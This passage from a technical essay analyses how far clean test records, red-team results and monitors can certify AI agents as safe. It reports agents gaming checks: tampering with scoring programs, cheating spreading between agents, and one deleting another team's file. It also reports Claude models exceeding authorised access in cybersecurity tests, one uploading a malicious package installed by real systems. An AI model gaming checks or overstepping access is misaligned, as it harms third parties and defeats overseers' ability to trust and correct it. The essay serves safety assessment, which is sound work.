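Kaur argues that better tests can provide more evidence than larger ones. Suppose a skilled red team would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models fail on 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts and safe ones on 0.05 percent, testers would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same reduction. The red team's success rates are illustrative, and somebody would have to measure them on models known to be safe or unsafe before relying on the result, because a team that succeeds against 90 percent of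 both kinds provides no evidence when it fails.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A certificate records only whether a run passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) also uses how close each test came to failure. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has some probability r of producing the harmful behaviour. A query with r = 0.0001 would almost certainly pass a single test, but its r still helps estimate the risk from worse queries that were not tested.

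Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate r for each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert r to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

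The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. On this line, the logarithm of r shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases take it to about −1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to have a risk of 1.7 percent.

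Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models and their base versions, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries.

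Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

These are good results for a method that needs no observed failures. But besides the original four premises, the method assumes that the pattern among the highest test scores continues into the untested region. It also requires test queries to come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests.

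### Later tests of the forecast

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts. It used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, estimated the risk on 30 percent of them, and forecast the chance that the worst query in the rest would exceed various thresholds. This was a mild test of extrapolation because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

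In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on a harder problem. They used toxic prompts from real users and forecast the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050 prompts.

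They trace such errors to three sources. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. Curvature in what should be a straight line can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of input that is missing from the test makes it too low. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. It may be impossible to predict these from the scores of ordinary prompts.

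This may explain why the original tests went better. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance by repeatedly giving one model the same instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than prompts from real users. An office assistant that reads mail from strangers receives more varied input.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This reduced the squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model must protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced it by a factor of about three. Clean runs from before the training no longer count, because the training changes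 the model.

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. One method, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models, divides a rare event into stages. If one input in 100 reaches a first danger level, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those leads to failure, the overall probability is one in a million. Testers can estimate each stage's probability from a few thousand inputs if they can generate new inputs that have already reached the previous level. This method uses observations instead of assuming a straight line, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it depends on causing many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

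## Prior confidence and monitors that may be perfect

The office assistant's 1,050 clean runs give only even odds that the next 1,050 will be clean, if the operator knows nothing else about the system. The operator usually knows more. For example, a short program that engineers have proved correct might enforce the payment cap. The system may then have no fault, meaning no flaw that could let the day's payments exceed the cap.

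Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show that if a system has no fault with probability θ, its chance of getting through any number of runs without a failure is at least θ. Without a prior belief that the system has no fault, an operator who wants to be 90 percent sure of 10,000 clean runs would have to know that the failure rate is at most about one in 100,000. By the zero-failure bound, showing that takes about 300,000 clean runs. A 90 percent belief that the system has no fault gives the same assurance before any runs. That assurance still holds if some tasks become more common, as long as no new kinds of task appear.

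The other 10 percent still matters. Few people would accept aircraft software that probably has no dangerous fault but would fail on one flight in a hundred if it had one. Clean runs help because they make high failure rates implausible.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Combining the two kinds of evidence normally requires a complete prior, and few experts can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs from the assessor. It then uses the prior that gives the worst prediction while agreeing with those beliefs.

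Suppose the assessor states only θ. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior then puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q. After n clean runs, the chance that the next N are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᴺ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ],

and the method chooses the q that makes this smallest. The worst q is never extreme. If q were close to 1, the clean record would already have ruled out a fault, and if q were close to 0, a fault would hardly matter.

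If θ = 0.5 and the assistant has completed 1,050 clean runs with 1,050 to come, the worst q is about one failure in 1,200 runs. At that rate, a faulty assistant has a 41 percent chance of completing 1,050 clean runs. These clean runs therefore raise the probability that the assistant is faultless from 50 percent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41), or 71 percent. The chance that the next 1,050 runs are clean is at least 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.41, or 83 percent.

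| Belief in faultlessness before the runs | Next 105 runs clean | Next 1,050 clean | Next 10,500 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least 90% | At least 48% | At least 16% |
| 50% | At least 97% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 90% | At least 99.6% | At least 97% | At least 93% |

The same record supports very different claims, depending on the assessor's initial belief. For the longest period, the 93 percent comes almost entirely from the 90 percent the assessor started with. An assessor with no belief in faultlessness, and no other stated belief, gets no guarantee.

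A prior that looks cautious can give a much more optimistic answer than the worst case. Suppose an assessor gives faultlessness a probability of 50 percent and otherwise treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Under this prior, a faulty assistant fails in half its runs on average. But 1,050 clean runs rule out nearly all such assistants, so the chance that the next 1,050 runs are also clean is 99.95 percent, compared with 83 percent in the worst case.

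Some assessors would rather state a limit on the failure rate than a probability of faultlessness. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99 percent confident that the rate is below 0.0005. Before any runs, the expert can claim only that the next run fails with a probability of at most about 0.0105, because the remaining 1 percent might mean certain failure. After 50 clean runs, this bound falls to 0.00057. Unless the expert also has at least a small belief in faultlessness, further clean runs never bring the bound below 0.0005, because the worst prior places the favourable 99 percent exactly at that limit.

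Which prior is worst also depends on what is being predicted. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the worst-case failure probability for one run to calculate the chance of surviving many. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values directly for future operation without failure.

A single failure reduces the probability of faultlessness to zero, so the argument no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the fault. For systems known to fail occasionally, such as self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with a few failures.

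### Where the belief comes from

Assessors can base θ on proofs, on the simplicity of the design and on the record of earlier products from the same process. They can know that those products ran for a long time without a visible failure, but they can't be certain that the products were faultless. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that suitable data are not widely available. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed asking aircraft certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw, but they reported no answers.

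For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car. The office assistant's payment program could support the belief in a similar way. θ would then have to cover every route to a payment, because a proof about the program doesn't apply to payments that bypass it.

### Staged deployment

An aircraft type may make only 1,000 test flights before approval but a billion flights over its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, not for the whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can justify flying a larger fleet for the next six months.

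Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that, given strong prior confidence, a clean record can support a claim about a period ten times as long. In their example, 10,000 hours of tests justify the first 100,000 hours of operation. With a prior belief of 95 percent, the formula above gives at least a 96 percent chance that such a period is clean, so the tests add only about one percentage point to the guarantee.

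An operator can make more use of the record with shorter stages. An operator who is 90 percent confident that the assistant is faultless could double the total number of runs at each stage, and each stage would have at least a 97 percent chance of being clean. Ten doublings would take the assistant from 1,050 runs to more than a million. The chance of any failure during those ten stages is at most 10 percent, because the operator is 90 percent confident that the assistant is faultless, and a faultless assistant would pass them all.

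*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a version for self-driving cars that ties each stage to a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss Koopman's objection to staged deployment that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. They agree that early users face a greater risk, but consider this ethical if strong prior evidence makes the risk acceptable from the start. This defence is reasonable when the prior evidence is sound, but if it is not, early users are the most likely to be harmed. Every stage also assumes that future runs resemble past ones.

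### A complex channel and a simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the primary system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Regulators accepted a claim of one in 1,000, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim.

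Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such channels would be wrong, because a demand that defeats one is often hard for the other too, just as two monitors can share blind spots. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a different product that is valid. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

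1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so Pr(system fails) ≤ Pr(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which demand arrives. If p_A and p_B are known, the two events are therefore independent, and

Pr(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

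The bound holds even if the channels do not fail independently, because it allows an imperfect B to fail on every demand that defeats A, which is the worst possible dependence. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares the calculation to drawing balls from two urns, one containing all the demands that could arise and the other containing all the programs that B's developers could have written.

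The result is an average over two cases. There is a 99 percent probability that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1 percent probability that B is imperfect and the system may fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. If a company installs the same B everywhere, the same case applies to all its systems.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a complex system with a simple monitor. Suppose the office assistant tries to exceed the payment cap in one run in 1,000 (p_A = 0.001), and the program that enforces the cap has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. The probability that a run breaks the cap is then at most 1 in 100,000. But if an attacker makes the assistant try in every run, p_A is 1 and the bound rises to 1 percent.

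### False alarms that do harm

A missed violation requires both a failure of the main system and an imperfect monitor. A false alarm requires only an imperfect monitor, so a reliable main system provides no protection against it. Apart from faults in shared parts, Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of false alarms by

(false-alarm rate if the monitor is imperfect) × (probability that it is imperfect in this respect).

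They say that if a false alarm is dangerous, the probability that the monitor is imperfect may have to be as low as one in a million. This requirement can be looser if tests show a low false-alarm rate. If an imperfect monitor would have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.001, a probability of imperfection of about 0.001 may be enough.

Such a calculation would not have helped the Airbus A300 whose displays went blank, because its monitor did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and suggest alternatives such as more redundancy in the aircraft's data connections.

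The A340 that lost two engines shows how avoiding false alarms can also cause harm. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. They recommend monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier. A false alarm would only have made the pilots check the fuel system.

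### Beliefs about the two channels

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 0.002 and p_B is 0.02. If they did not, both are 0. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.00002, twice the product of the averages.

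Littlewood and Rushby reply that such links come from causes common to both channels, such as misunderstood requirements or shared parts. They assign these causes a probability C and assume the system always fails when one is present. The bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B, where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's average estimates. With C = 0.00001, the earlier example gives 0.00002.

This limits the benefit of improving the channels. If p_A and p_B were both 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but C would still keep the bound at about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby accept that their method may be too crude for systems that need extremely low failure rates.

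Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid the problem by using only the assessor's separate beliefs about each channel. The resulting bound can be very pessimistic. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 0.00001, and 95 percent confident that p_B is below 0.01, gets a bound of about 5 percent, because the calculation has to allow for a 5 percent chance that A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is below 0.001 and p_B below 0.1, the bound falls to no more than one in 100,000. Nearly all the improvement comes from ruling out the extreme cases, so the assessor needs good evidence for that certainty.

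*Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) identifies a further problem when a channel fails during testing. The argument relies on the assumption that an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does. If A fails once and B handles that demand correctly, it follows that B must be perfect, so an assumption that was cautious before the test is now far too optimistic. An operator should therefore not treat one caught violation as proof that a monitor is perfect.

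### Perfect and nearly perfect

Perfection means that B never violates the critical safety requirements. A proof shows only that B meets a written specification, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a proof as evidence that lowers the estimate of p_B, not as a guarantee of perfection.

Clean runs are also weak evidence of perfection, because a program that fails once in a trillion runs would produce the same record. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note that, in the worst case, no number of clean runs increases confidence in perfection. They propose a weaker claim, that B is "quasi-perfect", which means that its failure probability is below some small number ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of about 0.0001 gives a 99 percent chance that B never fails. The bound becomes

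ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect.

Testing can support this claim more easily, but the extra term can dominate the bound. With ε = 0.0001 and the earlier values of p_A and p_B, the bound is about 0.00011, eleven times as high as before. With ε = 0.000001, it is about 0.000011, close to the original bound, but engineers then need much stronger evidence that B is quasi-perfect.

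### When the monitor is a learned model

The language model that judges whether the assistant's mail contains confidential text cannot serve as the possibly perfect channel. If it is known to miss some violations, p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A. The model may still stop most leaks, but the bound does not reflect this. Quasi-perfection does not help either if the model misses 10 percent of violations.

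Even if a better model had no known errors, engineers would still lack the evidence to support a belief that it is perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot understand the inner workings of learned models well enough to justify confidence that they have no faults. Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network satisfies a precise formula, but no such formula defines whether a text is confidential. How well the judge matches the rule's real meaning varies from text to text, and Littlewood and Rushby say that such a match should be measured as reliability, not perfection.

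Conservative Bayesian inference can still apply to learned models. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lets the assessor start from confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, based on evidence such as bounds on how well a network performs on new inputs. But this does not justify multiplying failure rates as if the agent and the judge failed independently. The operator has to measure how often the judge misses the violations that this agent attempts. If the agent attempts a leak in one run in 1,000 and the judge misses 10 percent of those attempts, one run in 10,000 results in a leak. This figure no longer holds if the agent starts attempting a different kind of leak.

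Another option is to put a simple check behind the learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers of guards that end in conventionally engineered components. For example, a short program could block all mail to outsiders once the assistant has opened a folder marked confidential. This program might be perfect at enforcing the marks, but it would not stop a leak from a folder somebody forgot to mark.

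Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards cannot avoid learned models. A self-driving car's guard, for instance, has to recognise other vehicles. Engineers may be able to prove that the guard brakes whenever it detects a vehicle too close ahead, but they still have to estimate how often it fails to detect one.

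## When future runs differ from the certified ones

An operator who uses 1,050 clean runs to predict the office assistant's next thousand assumes that the same system will do the same kind of work, that the runs are independent, that no runs are missing from the count, and that the assistant behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Any of these assumptions can be false even if every certificate is true.

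### A new model, prompt or tool

Replacing the model can greatly change an agent's behaviour. The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

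| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two Gemini 4 models belong to the same family, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, so a clean record with one model is weak evidence about another model from the same developer. Small differences in the table mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these rates don't predict how often an assistant that pays invoices would cheat.

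Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, but stricter instructions made four models cheat more. The method of cheating also changed, from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure, so a monitor that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

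The safest response to a change is to restart the count, but this limits how much evidence can accumulate. If the assistant completes 350 runs a month and its operator replaces the model every three months, no version will have more than 1,050 runs, so clean runs alone can never bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 0.29 percent.

The operator could instead argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one and carry over part of the record. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars in this way. The operator would need separate evidence that the change was an improvement. A change meant to make a model behave better can make it behave worse, as happened with the four models that cheated more under stricter instructions.

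### A different mix of work

The system can stay the same while its work changes. Suppose that 1,000 of the assistant's clean runs handled invoices and 50 handled legal letters. Fifty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8 percent on letters. If letters become half of the work, those runs are compatible with an overall failure rate of 2.9 percent, ten times the original limit.

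To make this correction, the operator needs a log of each task's type and must assume that the failure rate for each type has not changed. The log provides no limit on the failure rate for types of task it does not contain. As Jones and colleagues note, developers can use data from a trial with real users to make their tests more realistic, but this does not account for changes over time.

Tasks can also become longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the company observed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access. It then built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. This approach works only if the first failures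 are mild enough to learn from.

An old record can still have some value in new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and now faces spring and summer in the same city. Its software stays the same, but rain, darkness and heavy traffic occur in different proportions. Their assessor starts with three beliefs:

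- With 80 percent confidence, the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80 percent confidence, the same limit holds in summer.
- With 90 percent confidence, the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. This rests partly on data showing that difficult conditions make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones.

The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to conclude that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

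Some of their other figures appear too high. They report a guaranteed confidence of about 90 percent for 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure, but the prior below satisfies all three beliefs and gives only 85 percent.

| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
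| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |

With this prior, the winter record is worth about 160 summer scenarios, so old evidence still helps, but much less than the same amount of new evidence. However, a longer winter record can lower the guaranteed confidence. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, a car that never fails in winter but is unsafe in summer fits the record better than a car that is good in both seasons. The guaranteed confidence then falls to 76 percent, compared with 83 percent from the 200 summer scenarios alone.

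An assessor needs a detailed log to decide which old evidence still applies. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad assess a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. For one version of the software, they count the monitor's decisions separately under each set of conditions, such as a city junction by day, in dry weather, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Their results apply only until the software or the surroundings change significantly.

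They also found that missing details can make a cautious calculation too optimistic. Their assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that the monitor errs at most about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes some 900 billion correct decisions, which gives the assessor 95 percent confidence in the required limit, followed by a single error. The number of further correct decisions needed to regain that confidence depends on the log:

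- If the log shows only that an error occurred, roughly 10 billion are enough.
- If it shows whether the error was a false alarm or a missed danger, the assessor needs about 10 trillion.

A good monitor's errors might be nearly all of one type. If a good monitor's rare errors are almost always false alarms, a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor being assessed is not a good one. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error cannot take this into account. The larger figure also assumes that the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. Without one, no number of correct decisions restores the lost confidence.

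An assessor with an incomplete log can stay cautious by repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that fits the log and using the lowest result. The missing detail makes no difference before the first error.

### Runs that depend on each other

One thousand runs provide much less evidence if they are nearly identical. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with two probabilities. The first, x, is the probability that a run fails. The second, λ, is the probability that a run fails if the one before it failed. If λ equals x, successive runs are independent, and if λ is larger, failures tend to come in bursts. The probability of n clean runs is

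(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

An assistant that fails in 1 percent of its runs, but in bursts that last 100 runs on average (λ = 0.99), has an 89 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If the runs were independent, the chance would be 0.004 percent.

For small x, n runs provide about as much evidence as 1 + (n − 1)(1 − λ) independent ones. In this example, 1,000 runs count as 11 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to about 22 percent. An assistant's payments may be similarly dependent if it spends a month paying the same suppliers from the same kind of invoice, because whatever made the first payment go well also helps with the rest.

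A clean record cannot reveal this problem, because nobody can see whether failures cluster until some occur. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state how strongly they suspect dependence. In one example, the assessor is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also suspects that failures cluster, clean runs at first raise the guaranteed confidence but eventually lower it. An extremely long clean record begins to suggest that the tests were too easy, or that the program judging them misses failures.

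The result is less severe if the system may have no faults at all. Let θ be the prior probability that it has none, φ the prior probability that failures cluster, and b the required limit on the failure rate. As clean runs accumulate, the guaranteed confidence approaches

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ].

With θ = 0.7, φ = 0.1 and a very small b, this is about 88 percent, and no number of clean runs can raise it above that.

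A few isolated failures can eventually lead to more confidence than no failures would, because they are evidence that failures don't cluster. But each failure also greatly increases the number of runs the assessor needs.

An operator can make runs more independent by drawing tasks at random and resetting the assistant's memory and surroundings after each run. This is harder when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied 20,111 agents based on six frontier models, in 17 experiments that gave them chances to cheat on automated tests.

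When the shared record of earlier work was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Clearing the shared record was not enough either. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

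A network of 256 agents may therefore be closer to one trial than to 256. If agents will share their work in deployment, the operator should test whole networks and count each network once. Testing agents in isolation makes the runs more independent, but it measures the failure rate of isolated agents.

### Runs missing from the count

Anthropic found in 2026 that even a large search can miss relevant runs. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic examined those runs in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity.

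Runs without a verdict also belong in the count. Suppose the assistant has 1,050 certified runs and another ten that somebody stopped early. If all ten would have broken a rule, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6 percent instead of 0.29 percent. The operator can leave them out only with evidence that they were stopped for reasons unrelated to the assistant's behaviour. A power cut might qualify, but an employee's decision to stop a suspicious payment would not.

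When the operator stops counting can also matter. If the record contains no failures, the operator can recompute the usual 95 percent limit as often as they like, because the limit falls below the true failure rate only if the assistant goes long enough without failing, which has a probability of at most 5 percent. This no longer holds if the operator restarts the count after a failure or keeps counting after one. An operator who recomputes the ordinary limit after every run and stops when it looks good has many chances to get a limit that is too low. Given unlimited time, the limit is certain to fall below the true rate at some point.

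Statisticians avoid this problem with limits that are valid at any stopping time. The method can be understood as a series of bets. To test a possible failure rate p, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the outcome of each run, without borrowing, at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. If p is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. The operator therefore rejects p if the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

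One possible strategy spreads the bets evenly over all failure rates q between 0 and 1. After k failures in n runs, the gambler has

∫ qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dq / [pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

dollars. The upper limit is the highest p for which this amount is still below 20.

| Record | Limit if the number of runs is fixed in advance | Limit valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 1,050 runs | 0.29% | 0.94% |
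| One failure in 1,050 runs | 0.45% | 1.2% |

The limit is higher because the method lets the operator stop at any time. The method does not correct for missing or dependent runs, so the operator still needs a complete record of independent runs.

### An agent that treats tests differently

Suppose the assistant breaks a rule with probability p₁ when it classifies a run as a test, and with probability p₂ when it classifies the run as real work. If it classifies every test correctly, the probability of n tests without a violation is (1 − p₁)ⁿ. Because this doesn't depend on p₂, p₂ could still be anything from 0 to 1 after a billion tests without a violation.

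Tests give some information about p₂ if the assistant mistakes a share w of them for real work. A clean record of 1,050 tests then implies, with 95 percent confidence, that w × p₂ is at most 0.29 percent.

| Share of tests that the assistant takes for real work | Upper limit on p₂ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.1% | None |

More realistic tests increase w, but the operator also has to know how large w is. That requires finding out what the agent takes to be real, and the agent's own statements may be unreliable evidence.

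The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 illustrate this difficulty. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous,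 in which case it stopped.

Other models responded differently. An internal research model first concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, and stopped its attack once it realised this was wrong. But in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

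In the Mythos 5 incident, the model did harm while describing real systems as a test. This differs from the usual concern, which is that an agent will behave well because it recognises a test. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent behaves more safely in tests than in real use, or that it correctly recognises which situation it is in. A monitor that accepts the agent's account of the situation can also mistake real systems for a test.

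Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems. Repeating the simulation would give a more precise estimate of the 30 percent rate, but would not show what the models do when they believe their environment is real.

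Auditing a random sample of real runs avoids the need for realistic tests. It measures p₂ directly if the agent cannot tell which runs the operator will audit. But the first failures may do real harm because they happen during real work. This approach is reasonable when the operator can undo mistakes or introduce the agent in small stages, but dangerous when a single failure would be catastrophic.

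### Which assumptions a shield removes

A shield whose guarantee holds for every controller makes some of these assumptions unnecessary, because the guarantee also covers an agent that behaves well only in tests and an agent that copies its teammates' cheating.

| Change | Prediction from clean runs | Guarantee from a shield |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Needs new runs | Still holds |
| Agent recognises tests | May be wrong for real work | Still holds |
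| Tools or surroundings respond differently | Needs new runs | Needs a new model of the environment |
| New tool, permission or route around the shield | Needs new runs | Needs a new analysis |
| New definition of harm | Needs a fresh check of the old logs | Needs a new calculation |

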